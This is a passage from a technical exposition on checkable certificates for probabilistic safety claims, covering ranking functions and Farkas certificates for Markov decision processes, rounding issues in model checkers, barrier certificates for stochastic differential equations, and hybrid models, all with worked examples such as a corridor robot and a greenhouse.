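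Part of the problem is states such as Finished, from which the machine can never reach Harm. The checker can require a value of 0 for these. *End components*, the groups of states in which a policy could stay for ever, are harder to handle. Suppose that Degraded has a third action, "wait", which leaves the machine in Degraded, and that the risk is claimed to be at least 0.9 from Degraded and 0.09 from Normal. The claim passes in Degraded because the sum for "wait" is exactly 0.9, and it passes in Normal because the sum there is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The claimed risk is more than 16 times the true risk, and it passes only because of "wait", which never leads to harm.

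Chatterjee and colleagues rule out such claims with a *ranking function*, which gives each state a rank that is a whole number or infinity. Harm has rank 0. Any other state with a finite rank must have an action that can lead to a state of lower rank, and the expected value of $x$ after this action must be at least the value claimed for the state. Every state with a claimed risk above 0 needs a finite rank.

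The false claim fails this test because, in Degraded, only "wait" has an expected value as high as 0.9, and it leads back to Degraded, so the rank does not decrease. A valid certificate assigns 0.0055 to Normal and 0.055 to Degraded. The expected value of "continue" in Degraded is then 0.055225, which is above the required 0.055, and this action can lead directly to Harm. Degraded can therefore have rank 1 and Normal rank 2. Together with the upper bound, this proves that the maximum risk from Normal is between 0.0055 and 0.006.

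Finite ranks are enough because they guarantee a positive probability of reaching Harm within a bounded number of steps from every state with a positive value. If the policy keeps choosing actions that can lower the rank, the probability that the process is still in such states shrinks to zero. The claimed values must then come from runs that reach Harm.

The upper-bound test needs no ranking function, even with end components. For "wait", it only compares 0.06 with 0.06. Lower bounds, which claim that a system reaches its target with at least a given probability, do need a ranking function. Xia and Cosner study a claim of this kind. If a lower bound must hold for every policy, every available action must have a chance of leading to a lower rank.

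Similar certificates exist for expected totals, such as the expected cost of repairs before a job ends. Suppose each repair costs 1, and the job then either ends or needs another repair, with equal probability. The expected cost is 2, which satisfies $x = 1 + x/2$. Infinity also satisfies this equation, so a careless test for lower bounds would accept an infinite cost. Chatterjee and colleagues again add a ranking function, which here shows that the process has a positive probability of never ending from any state to which the certificate assigns an infinite expected cost.

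### Farkas certificates and witnessing subsystems

An older kind of certificate comes from linear programming. Farkas' lemma states that a system of linear inequalities either has a solution or can be combined, using non-negative weights, into an obvious contradiction such as $0 \le -1$. In the second case, the weights certify that no solution exists. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) applies this lemma to MDPs.

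For an upper bound on the maximum probability of harm, a Farkas certificate satisfies the same inequalities as the one-step test. The two methods differ when the claim is that some policy's risk is at least a given number. The Farkas certificate then contains a number $y(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, which we can think of as the average number of times the process takes action $a$ in state $s$. The process cannot leave a state more often than it starts or arrives there.

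For the original machine, without "wait", let $y$ be 1.1 for "run", 0.11 for "continue" and 0 for "repair". The checker confirms that

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Normal:}\quad & 1.1 \le 1 + 0.95 \times 0.11 = 1.1045 \\ \text{Degraded:}\quad & 0.11 \le 0.1 \times 1.1 = 0.11 \\ \text{Harm:}\quad & 0.05 \times 0.11 = 0.0055 \end{aligned}$$

The first line contains a 1 because the machine starts in Normal. The last line gives the average number of arrivals in Harm. The machine can enter Harm only once, so this number is also the probability of entering it, and some policy has a risk of at least 0.0055.

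Farkas certificates require that every policy eventually leads to a final state. If the model has other end components, software must first merge them, and an error in that step can make the result wrong. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) therefore certifies the search for end components as well. In tests on 167 models, certification added less than a quarter to the running time of the search for about 88 per cent of the models. For some models with more than 15 million states or very many end components, it nearly doubled the time or exceeded the 10-minute limit.

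For a claim about a single probability, fixed-point certificates are quicker to produce than Farkas certificates. Baier, Chau and colleagues found that fixed-point certificates need only one run of policy iteration, while Farkas certificates also require computing $y$. However, Farkas certificates extend to several requirements at once, for example that a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01. The size of these certificates grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the number of requirements.

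A *witnessing subsystem* is a part of the model that is enough to prove a lower bound. Deleting states can only remove ways of reaching harm, so if the risk in the remaining part is at least 0.0055, the risk in the whole model is too. A small subsystem shows an engineer which states are responsible for the danger. But Funke and colleagues point out that a witnessing subsystem makes a poor certificate, because the checker has to solve its equations from scratch. Finding the smallest subsystem is also NP-complete, even for Markov chains without cycles, so no known method is fast in every case.

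The states with positive values in a Farkas certificate for a lower bound always form a witnessing subsystem. One computation can therefore produce both a list of inequalities for the checker and a part of the model for the engineer to inspect.

### Rounding errors and how to prevent them

The checker that Chatterjee and colleagues built uses exact fractions, but most model checkers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. This can spoil a certificate that is almost exactly right. Suppose a program keeps three significant digits. It would round the exact risks for the machine to 0.00552 and 0.0552. The sum for "continue" is then

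$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.00552 = 0.055244 > 0.0552$$

and the checker rejects the certificate. Real programs keep about 16 digits, so their errors are much smaller, but an inequality that fails in the sixteenth digit still fails.

*Safe rounding* rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down. In this example, it gives 0.00553 and 0.0553, which pass for all three actions. The other remedy, *smoothing*, moves each value only part of the way to its new value:

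$$B_\gamma(x) = \gamma\, x + (1-\gamma)\, B(x)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step that would lower the value for Degraded from 0.06 to 0.0557 lowers it only to 0.05957, so convergence is slower. Smoothing does not change the fixed points, and a list passes the smoothed test exactly when it passes the ordinary one. But after enough rounds, smoothing makes the values fall strictly from one round to the next, which leaves a small margin for rounding errors.

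Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and compared exact policy iteration with seven variants of interval iteration. Each method had to certify an upper and a lower bound for every state, with a relative difference of at most $10^{-6}$, using 16 GB of memory and at most 15 minutes. The results for five of the eight methods, as Chatterjee and colleagues give them, were:

| Method | Valid certificate | Invalid certificate | No result |
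|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, smoothing ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| Interval iteration, both remedies ($\gamma = 0.05$) | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Ordinary interval iteration produced more invalid certificates than valid ones. The likely cause is rounding, so its bounds may still have been close to the true values. But a user who needs a proof cannot tell a harmless rounding error from a serious bug without further work.

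Safe rounding alone still left 147 invalid certificates. One possible reason is that Storm converts the model's probabilities to the nearest floating-point numbers before it starts. If it rounds a probability of harm down then, rounding up later may not make up for it.

Exact policy iteration and interval iteration with both remedies often succeeded on different problems, and at least one of them certified 396 of the 447 problems (89 per cent). The total is slightly uncertain because Chatterjee and colleagues describe the set as 366 problems from a standard collection and 71 others, which makes 437, but the results for every method add up to 447. The success rate is about nine in ten with either total.

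### The cost of certificates

Producing a certificate with exact policy iteration usually took no more than twice as long as ordinary model checking. Producing one with interval iteration and both remedies usually took about 1.5 to 4 times as long. Certificate production usually took less than a minute for models with up to $10^5$ states, and usually exceeded the time limit for models with more than $10^7$ states.

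Chatterjee and colleagues also wrote a separate checker. They proved in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean, that every certificate the checker accepts gives a true bound, and they generated the checker's code from the same formal development. The user still has to trust some unverified steps, including the one that turns a model file into a table of states. The checker finished within a few seconds on models with up to about $10^5$ states, and usually within 30 seconds on models with up to about $10^6$. Much of this time went into reading the files, so a more compact format could make the checker considerably faster.

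Checks were useful during development too. Chatterjee and colleagues found and fixed several bugs in their additions to Storm because the certificates failed.

### Verifying the algorithm instead

Another way to get trustworthy results is to prove that the model checker's code is correct. Kohlen and colleagues did this for interval iteration. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that the algorithm returns true upper and lower bounds, then refined it step by step into fast low-level code and proved that each step preserves this property. The code uses safe rounding throughout. It also stores each probability in the model as two floating-point numbers, one rounded down and one rounded up, so converting the model to floating point cannot make a bound false.

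This code, built into mcsta, ran about as fast as the unverified versions on 49 problems with between $10^6$ and $10^8$ states, and no run reached the 10-minute limit. Verified code can therefore handle models up to 100 times larger than those the certificate checker processes in about 30 seconds.

But the proof covers only this algorithm, and developers would have to revise it whenever they changed the code, whereas a certificate checker stays valid no matter how the search changes. Kohlen and colleagues see this as the main advantage of certificates, but warn that a checker has to read the whole model, which may limit its speed.

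Their proof also left out the preparatory step of removing troublesome end components from the model. Kohlen (2025) has since released machine-checked proofs for a longer sequence of steps, which includes this one when computing a minimum probability. Such a tool can prove that the machine without "wait" reaches Finished with a probability of at least 0.994 under every policy. Since this machine always ends in Finished or Harm, this means the risk of Harm is at most 0.006.

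### Opponents and very large models

Later work extends certificates to *stochastic games*, in which the system chooses the action in some states and an opponent chooses it in others. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) gives certificates that the system stays within a chosen set of states with at least a given probability. The inequalities restrict the system's choice in each state separately, so they could also help screen actions during operation.

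These certificates also cover policies that remember the entire past. The proof uses *supermartingales*, which are random quantities whose expected next value is never above their present value. The values in the machine's certificate form a supermartingale. In Degraded, for example, the value is 0.06 and the expected next value is 0.0557 or 0.0518, depending on the action. These expected values don't depend on earlier events, so even a policy with a long memory cannot raise the risk above the bound.

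All the certificates so far contain at least one number for every state, which rules them out for models with $10^{10}$ states or more. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that avoids such a list for models without probabilities. After solving a problem, the model checker responds to a series of queries from a verifier. The verifier can then confirm the result with little computation, even for very large models. A wrong result has a small chance of passing, which the user can set. A user with a modest computer could therefore have a powerful but untrusted server do the work. *iSMC* cannot check bounds on the probability of harm.

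## Certificates for continuous-time random motion

The certificates for finite models list one number for each state. A robot's position can take infinitely many values, so its certificate has to be a formula, such as $V(x) = x^2$, that assigns a number to every position. The central requirement is still that the expected value of $V$ does not rise, or rises only slowly. But continuous motion has no next step over which to compute this expectation, so the one-step test needs a replacement.

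### Why checks at fixed moments miss harm

Checking the state only at the end of each short time step can miss harm that occurs between checks. For example, the random jitter $W$ in a stochastic differential equation (SDE) is a *Brownian motion*. It starts at 0, is always equally likely to move up or down, and has a normal distribution with variance $t$ after time $t$. Suppose harm occurs when $W$ reaches 2 and the horizon is one time unit. The probability that $W$ is above 2 at the end is 0.0228, but the probability that it reaches 2 at any time up to then is twice that, 0.0455.

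The factor of two comes from the *reflection principle*. A path that reaches 2 before the end is then equally likely to finish above or below 2. Every path that finishes above 2 must have crossed it, so a check at the end finds exactly half of the harmful paths.

Halving the error takes four times as many checks. With 100 evenly spaced checks, the probability of finding $W$ above 2 at least once is still about 0.006 too low, and with 400 it is about 0.003 too low.

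Dividing time into steps can also change the motion. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, compare a quantity that shrinks continuously at a rate of one half with a model that subtracts half of it once per time unit. After one unit, 61 per cent of the quantity is left in the continuous model and 50 per cent in the stepwise one. They conclude that a certificate for the stepwise model gives no formal guarantee for the continuous one.

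### The generator

The replacement for the one-step test is the *generator*, written $\mathcal{L}$. It gives the expected rate of change of $V$ at each state:

$$\mathcal{L}V(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}[V(x_h)] - V(x)}{h}$$

where $x_h$ is the state a short time $h$ after the process leaves $x$. For an SDE in one dimension with drift $f$ and noise strength $g$, this limit has a simple formula:

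$$\mathcal{L}V(x) = f(x)\,V'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(x)^2\,V''(x)$$

The first term is the drift times the slope of $V$, as in ordinary calculus. The second term exists because noise changes the average of a curved function. Suppose $V(x) = x^2$ and the noise moves the state by $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ with equal probability. The average position stays the same, but the average of $(x+\delta)^2$ and $(x-\delta)^2$ is $x^2 + \delta^2$, so the expected value of $V$ rises.

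Leaving out the second term gives wrong answers. Neustroev and colleagues use the example $dX = X\,dt + X\,dW$. Without the noise, $X$ grows like $e^{t}$. With the noise, the solution is $X_t = x_0 e^{t/2 + W_t}$, so the logarithm of $X$ grows at an average rate of 1/2 instead of 1. In several dimensions, the slope becomes a gradient and the second derivative becomes a matrix, but the two terms have the same roles.

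The formula uses only the drift, the noise strength, and the first and second derivatives of $V$, so we can evaluate it without solving the SDE or working out where the process will be later.

### From a limited rise to a bound on risk

Suppose $V$ is never negative, is at least $M$ in every harmful state, and satisfies $\mathcal{L}V \le c$ wherever it is below $M$, for some constant $c \ge 0$. Follow the process until $V$ first reaches $M$ or the horizon $T$ runs out, whichever happens first, and let $\tau$ be that moment. Dynkin's formula, the counterpart for random motion of integrating a rate of change, gives

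$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_\tau)] = V(x_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\int_0^\tau \mathcal{L}V(x_s)\,ds\Big] \le V(x_0) + cT$$

because the rate is at most $c$ and the time is at most $T$. Now look at the same expectation from below. Each path on which $V$ reached $M$ contributes $M$, and every other path contributes at least 0, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_\tau)] \ge M \cdot \Pr[V \text{ reaches } M \text{ by time } T]$$

Putting the two together gives the barrier bound:

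$$\Pr[V \text{ reaches } M \text{ by time } T] \le \frac{V(x_0) + cT}{M}$$

A path cannot enter a harmful state unless $V$ reaches $M$, so the same number bounds the probability of harm. Stopping at $\tau$ solves the problem of missed crossings, because a path that touches the harmful region and would come back out stops on contact, and the expectation includes it.

If $c = 0$, the horizon drops out of the formula:

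$$\Pr[V \text{ ever reaches } M] \le \frac{V(x_0)}{M}$$

This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It holds for every supermartingale that is never negative. For example, a gambler who starts with one pound, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot borrow has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever holding 100 pounds. The certificates for upper bounds in finite models are a special case. They assign 1 to harm, so $M = 1$ and the bound is the number they assign to the starting state.

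### Several certificates for one robot

A delivery robot drives along a corridor. Let $X$ be its distance in metres from the centre line, with negative values on the left, and let time run in seconds. The steering policy pulls the robot back towards the centre while bumps in the floor push it around:

$$dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$$

The robot starts in the centre and hits a wall if $|X|$ reaches 0.5. The operator wants to prove that the probability of hitting a wall within 10 seconds is at most one in ten thousand.

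The simplest candidate is $V(x) = x^2$. Its first derivative is $2x$ and its second is 2, so

$$\mathcal{L}V(x) = -x \cdot 2x + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.01 \cdot 2 = 0.01 - 2x^2 \le 0.01$$

$V$ is 0 at the start and 0.25 at the wall, so the bound is $(0 + 0.01 \times 10)/0.25 = 0.4$. The bound is sound but 4,000 times the operator's limit.

Another candidate is $V(x) = e^{50x^2}$, which rises very steeply near the walls. The same calculation gives

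$$\mathcal{L}V(x) = (0.5 - 50x^2)\,e^{50x^2}$$

The right-hand side is largest at $x = 0$, so $c = 0.5$. At the start $V$ is 1, and at the wall it is $e^{12.5}$, or about 268,000. The bound is $(1 + 0.5 \times 10)/268{,}000$, about $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which meets the threshold.

| Certificate | Value at the start | Limit $c$ on the generator | Value at the wall | Bound for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
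| $x^2$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| $x^4$ | 0 | 0.000225 | 0.0625 | 0.036 |
| $e^{50x^2}$ | 1 | 0.5 | $2.7 \times 10^5$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $e^{88x^2}$ | 1 | 3.5 | $3.6 \times 10^9$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Every row describes the same robot, whose true probability of hitting a wall is below one in a billion, so even the last bound is more than ten times too high. An operator who tried only $x^2$ might send the robot back for redesign when the problem was the certificate. But a certificate that is too steep also weakens the bound. With $e^{95x^2}$, the generator can reach almost 500, and the bound goes back up to about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

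A better certificate also covers a longer trip. The bound stays below one in ten thousand for 51 seconds with $e^{50x^2}$ and for more than 28 hours with $e^{88x^2}$. No certificate can keep the bound that low forever, because the bumps never stop and the robot is certain to hit a wall eventually.

### Reaching a target before harm

A robot that only has to get back to its charging dock is exposed to risk for a limited time, even if nobody knows in advance how long the trip will take. The claim is then Xia and Cosner's, that the robot is likely enough to reach its target before the unsafe set. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, state a rule for SDEs that they adapt from Neustroev and colleagues. It asks for a number $\beta > 0$ and a twice continuously differentiable function $V$ on a closed, bounded region such that

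- $V \ge 0$ everywhere in the region,
- $V \le 1$ at every starting state,
- $V \ge \beta$ at every unsafe state, which includes the edge of the region,
- $\mathcal{L}V < 0$ at every state outside the target and the unsafe set.

The probability of reaching the target before the unsafe set is then at least $1 - 1/\beta$.

$V$ starts at 1 or less and must reach $\beta$ before the process can become unsafe. By Ville's inequality, $V$ reaches $\beta$ with probability at most $1/\beta$. The proof must also rule out that the process never reaches either the target or the unsafe set. The generator is negative wherever the last condition applies, and because the region is closed and bounded, it is below some fixed $-\varepsilon$ there. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, Dynkin's formula bounds the expected time in these states by $1/\varepsilon$. The process must therefore leave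 them, and it can do so only by entering the target or the unsafe set.

Suppose the robot starts 1 metre from its dock and moves towards it at an average of half a metre per second, with a noise strength of 0.5. A staircase is 3 metres from the dock. Take $V(x) = e^{3.9(x-1)}$, where $x$ is the distance to the dock. Applying the generator to $V$ gives $-0.049\,V$, which is negative everywhere. $V$ is 1 at the start and $e^{7.8}$, about 2,440, at the staircase. The probability of reaching the staircase before the dock is therefore at most 1/2,440, or about 4.1 in 10,000, so the robot reaches the dock first with a probability of at least 0.9995. The true risk is about 3.3 in 10,000.

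To prove a risk of at most one in ten thousand, $V$ would have to grow by a factor of 10,000 between the start and the unsafe set. A risk of zero would need an infinite factor. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a very similar rule for processes that move in steps, therefore excludes the case where there is an unsafe set and the required probability is 1.

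Neustroev and colleagues also bound the probability that the system stays in the target once it has arrived. This bound requires $V$ to keep falling inside the target until it reaches a still lower level. They assume the policy has a resting point where the drift and the noise both vanish. The corridor robot has no such point, because the bumps continue even when the robot is exactly in the centre.

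### From polynomials to neural networks

Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas brought Ville's inequality into safety verification with *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), which used it to bound the risk of an SDE over an unlimited horizon. In *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems* (2012), Steinhardt and Tedrake let the expected value rise at a rate bounded by the constant $c$ above. This made the method usable for systems such as the corridor robot, for which harm is certain in the long run.

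For years the usual way to find $V$ was to search for a polynomial with *sum-of-squares programming*. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and software can search for such sums efficiently. Neustroev and colleagues point out that this restricts the method to models whose equations are polynomials. That restriction excludes a pendulum, whose equations contain a sine, and almost any neural network policy.

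Researchers therefore began to train neural networks to serve as $V$. Žikelić and colleagues trained a policy and its certificate together, for processes that move in steps. Neustroev and colleagues presented the first such method for continuous time, but Kong and colleagues note that its examples have only two dimensions. Their own method handles up to five dimensions with certificates that satisfy every inequality at every point. They also train certificates for systems with ten dimensions, but there the inequalities are only known, with high confidence, to hold outside a small part of the state space. If they fail in that part, the bound on the risk may fail too, so it is not a sound bound.

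### When a certificate must exist

If a search finds no certificate, the policy may be too risky or the search may have been too narrow. In a finite model, every true bound has a certificate, but for a long time nobody knew how far this extends to SDEs. For motion without noise, *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (2026) cites an older theorem that every differential equation which is safe with some margin has a barrier certificate.

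Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, settles the question for a large class of SDEs with a finite horizon. The certificate is a function $v(x,t)$ of the state and the time remaining. To prove that the probability of leaving the safe region within time $T$ is at most $p$, it must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} \partial v/\partial t &\ge \mathcal{L}v && \text{throughout the safe region} \\ v(x,t) &\ge 1 && \text{on its boundary} \\ v(x,0) &\ge 0 && \text{when no time remains} \\ v(x,T) &\le p && \text{at every starting state} \end{aligned}$$

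The exact probability of leaving within time $t$ satisfies the first line with equality, just as the exact probabilities in a finite model satisfy the Bellman equations. Any function that satisfies the inequalities is an upper bound on the exact probability. Conversely, Xue proves that if the exact probability is strictly below $p$ at every starting state, then some polynomial satisfies all four lines.

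To prove the converse, Xue takes the exact probability for a slightly longer time, $t + \delta$, and adds a small term that grows with $t$. The extra time is necessary because the exact probability is discontinuous when no time remains, where it is 1 on the boundary and 0 immediately inside. The resulting function is smooth and satisfies all four inequalities with a positive margin, so a polynomial can approximate it and its derivatives closely enough to satisfy them too.

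The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The safe region is bounded and has a smooth boundary. A rectangular room does not qualify, because it has corners.
- The drift and the noise strength vary without sudden jumps as the state changes.
- Noise acts in every direction at every point. Many models of vehicles violate this, because they apply noise to the velocity, and the position changes only through the velocity.
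- The true probability is strictly below the threshold.

A certificate may well exist when an assumption fails, but the theorem does not promise one.

If the model has polynomial equations and regions described by polynomial inequalities, sum-of-squares programming will eventually find the certificate if the user keeps raising the polynomial degree, but nobody knows in advance which degree is enough. Xue tests this on a Brownian motion that starts within 0.1 of the centre of the interval from $-1$ to 1 and must stay inside for one time unit. The true probability of leaving is at most 0.634. Degree 4 can certify a bound of 0.8 and degree 8 is enough for 0.7, but 0.66 requires degree 16. In a two-dimensional example with a true probability of about 0.15, degree 12 certifies a bound of 0.16.

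These results are far from a threshold of one in ten thousand. A bound that is 0.026 too high is good when the true probability is 0.634, but it cannot show that a probability of 0.00001 is below the threshold. Higher degrees also quickly increase the computation required. A polynomial of degree 16 in the state and time has 153 coefficients for one state variable, about 75,000 for five and 13 million for ten.

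The restriction to a bounded region matters too. In *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems*, Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) study certificates that a process reaches a target with probability 1, when the process moves in steps and can go arbitrarily far. They construct a polynomial system that reaches its target with probability 1 but has no polynomial certificate. A simpler example is a random walk on a line, with each step drawn uniformly from between $-1$ and 1. It returns to the neighbourhood of 0 with probability 1. The function $|x|$ can certify this because its expected value stays constant away from 0. A quadratic function $ax^2 + bx + c$ cannot, because its expected value rises by $a/3$ at every step.

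Similar existence results now cover other claims. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves one for the claim that an SDE reaches a target before leaving the safe region, with no time limit. The proof discounts late arrivals slightly, and the discount must be small enough to work for every starting state at once. Xue and Ong (2026) solve the same problem for discrete-time processes in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*. Both results again require a strict margin between the true probability and the threshold.

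Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) study certificates for Markov chains with countably infinite state spaces. Besides avoiding harm and reaching targets, they cover a wide range of properties of infinite runs, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". They show that certificates can come as close to the true probability as the user likes, and that an exact certificate exists if the property holds with probability 1.

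Some policies may come with a certificate, which an existence theorem alone does not provide. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a policy by trial and error, often also estimates a *value function*, which is the expected total reward from each state under the policy, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from a constant gives a certificate. Their theorem assumes that the policy already satisfies its specification with probability 1 and, in one version, that it makes progress within a bounded expected time. They tested it on small grid worlds, where they could compute the value function exactly. A value function estimated by a neural network would still need a check at every state.

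### A published guarantee that was false

A certificate is worth only as much as the theorem behind it. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contains a theorem that promised more than a small risk. It uses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. If the policy ensures that

$$\mathcal{L}h(x) \ge -h(x)$$

at every state where $h$ is positive, then, according to the theorem, the system stays safe forever with probability 1.

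Without noise, the condition keeps a system safe by forcing it to slow down as it approaches the boundary, so that it never gets there. But noise does not weaken near a boundary. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with Brownian motion as a counterexample. Let the safe region be the numbers from 0 upwards and let $h(x) = x$. The drift is zero and $h$ is a straight line, so $\mathcal{L}h = 0$, which is at least $-x$ at every safe state, and the condition holds. Yet by the reflection principle, a Brownian motion that starts at 1 becomes negative within one time unit with a probability of 32 per cent. Over unlimited time, it does so with probability 1.

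The mistake was in the original proof's induction, which divides time into intervals that begin and end when $h$ crosses a certain level and proves the claim for one interval after another. This covers all of time only if the intervals keep moving forward. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often in the first instant after reaching it, so all the intervals shrink to a single moment and the induction never gets past it.

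In the same letter, So and colleagues prove a corrected version, which adds the squared noise strength of $h$, divided by $h$, to the right-hand side of the condition. If the noise does not fade near the boundary, this term grows without limit there, so the policy must push back with unlimited force. With constant noise, a push that grows faster than $1/h$ keeps the system inside, but one that grows only like $1/\sqrt{h}$ still lets it reach the boundary with positive probability. Real motors have a maximum force, so an operator facing steady noise at the boundary has to accept a small probability of harm over a limited time.

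By 2023, at least five other papers had used the false guarantee. A checker would not have caught the error, because every inequality in the Brownian example is true and only the conclusion is wrong. For finite models, the machine-checked proof by Chatterjee and colleagues covers the step from the inequalities to the conclusion.

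## Models that combine continuous motion with sudden changes

One equation described the corridor robot for its whole trip. In many other systems, an event such as a heater switching on, a sensor failing or a foot hitting the ground abruptly changes the state or the equation it follows. A stochastic hybrid model describes such a system with several *modes*, an SDE for each mode, and rules for the jumps between modes.

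### A greenhouse with a failing sensor

Suppose the seedlings in a greenhouse die if the temperature $x$ reaches 32 degrees. A thermostat turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22. If its sensor fails while the heater is running, the heater stays on until a gardener notices. With time in hours, the model has three modes:

| Mode | Motion | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | $dx = 2\,dt + dW$ | to Off when $x$ reaches 22; to Stuck at a rate of 0.001 per hour |
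| Off | $dx = -0.5\,dt + dW$ | to Heating when $x$ reaches 18 |
| Stuck | $dx = 2\,dt + dW$ | to Heating at a rate of 2.5 per hour |

The state now consists of the mode and the temperature. The thermostat's jumps are *forced* when the temperature reaches a boundary, while the failure and the repair happen at random times. The state after a jump can also be random. Here the gardener airs the greenhouse during the repair, so the temperature afterwards is drawn uniformly from between 14 and 18 degrees.

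*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) groups models by where they allow chance: some allow it only in the jumps, some in the motion and the switching, and general models in many parts. The greenhouse is a general model.

Cutting time into small steps does not always remove the difficulty. *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation* (2025) warns that choosing a suitable step size can be as hard as treating time as continuous, particularly if the model has *Zeno behaviour*, meaning infinitely many jumps in a finite time. An example is an idealised ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at each bounce, so the time between bounces shrinks by the same share.

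### A condition for the motion and a condition for the jumps

A certificate for a hybrid model assigns a number $V(q,x)$ to each mode $q$ and continuous state $x$. Jumps at random times fit into the generator as an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}V(q,x) = f_q(x)\,V'(q,x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_q(x)^2\,V''(q,x) + r_q(x)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V(q^+,x^+)] - V(q,x)\big) \;\le\; c$$

The first two terms come from the drift and noise in the mode's SDE. In the third, $r_q(x)$ is the jump rate and $(q^+,x^+)$ is the random state after the jump. A jump happens within a short time $h$ with probability about $r_q(x)\,h$, so jumps contribute to the rate of change of $V$'s expected value, as drift and noise do. If there are several kinds of jump, each adds a term.

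A forced jump has no rate. It happens with certainty at the boundary and takes no time, so it needs a condition of its own at every boundary state $(q^-,x^-)$ that the process can reach:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(q^+,x^+)] \;\le\; V(q^-,x^-)$$

If both conditions hold, $V$ rises on average by at most $c$ per hour between forced jumps and does not rise at the jumps. If the model also has no Zeno behaviour, the barrier bound $(V_0 + cT)/M$ still applies, where $V_0$ is the starting value of $V$ and $M$ is its value at harm. In the greenhouse, the temperature must move 4 degrees between forced jumps, so infinitely many of them cannot occur in a finite time.

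Suppose an engineer checks only the condition on the generator. The proposed certificate is 0 in Heating and $e^{x-32}$ in the other two modes, so it equals 1 at 32 degrees. The generator is

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Off:}\quad & -0.5\,e^{x-32} + 0.5\,e^{x-32} = 0 \\ \text{Stuck:}\quad & 2\,e^{x-32} + 0.5\,e^{x-32} + 2.5\,(0 - e^{x-32}) = 0 \\ \text{Heating:}\quad & 0.001\,(e^{x-32} - 0) \le 0.001\,e^{-10} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-8} \end{aligned}$$

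If the greenhouse starts in Heating, where $V$ is 0, the formula wrongly gives a risk of at most $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ over 1,000 hours, which would meet a threshold of one in ten thousand. After each switch-off at 22 degrees, there is a probability of about 1 in 22,000 that random jitter alone takes the temperature to 32 before it falls to 18. A heating and cooling cycle lasts ten hours on average, so 1,000 hours contain about 100 switch-offs. The true risk is therefore about 0.45 per cent, 100 times the supposed bound.

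The jump condition reveals the error because $V$ increases from 0 to $e^{-10}$, or about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, when the heater switches off. The engineer counted none of these increases, although each one represents a real risk.

This greenhouse doesn't meet the threshold, so no certificate can prove that it does. Suppose the engineer adds a vent that opens whenever the heater is off, so that the greenhouse cools by 2 degrees an hour instead of half a degree. A suitable certificate is $e^{4(x-32)}$ in both Off and Heating, and still $e^{x-32}$ in Stuck. Forced jumps no longer change its value. In Heating, the motion raises it by less than $10^{-16}$ per hour, so nearly all of $c$ comes from sensor failures. The bound is again $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, but it is now sound and about ten times the true risk.

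### What no algorithm can do

No program can determine, for every hybrid model, whether it is safe, even if the models are limited to those without chance. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies *hybrid automata*, which have modes and continuous variables but no probabilities. It proves that reachability, the question of whether an automaton can ever get to a given state, is undecidable for automata with ordinary clocks and just one stopwatch, a clock that can pause.

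Their proof shows that such an automaton can simulate a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer that can run any program even though its only memory is two whole numbers. A continuous variable can store a whole number $n$ of any size, for example as $1/2^n$. An algorithm for reachability could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

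Henzinger and colleagues also identify a class of automata for which an algorithm always finishes. In each mode, every variable must change at a rate between fixed limits. For example, a water level might fall by 2 to 4 centimetres per second. The automaton cannot compare two variables with different limits, and it must give a variable a new value whenever that variable's limits change. Even a simple thermostat breaks the last rule, because switching the heater changes the limits on the temperature's rate of change without resetting the temperature.

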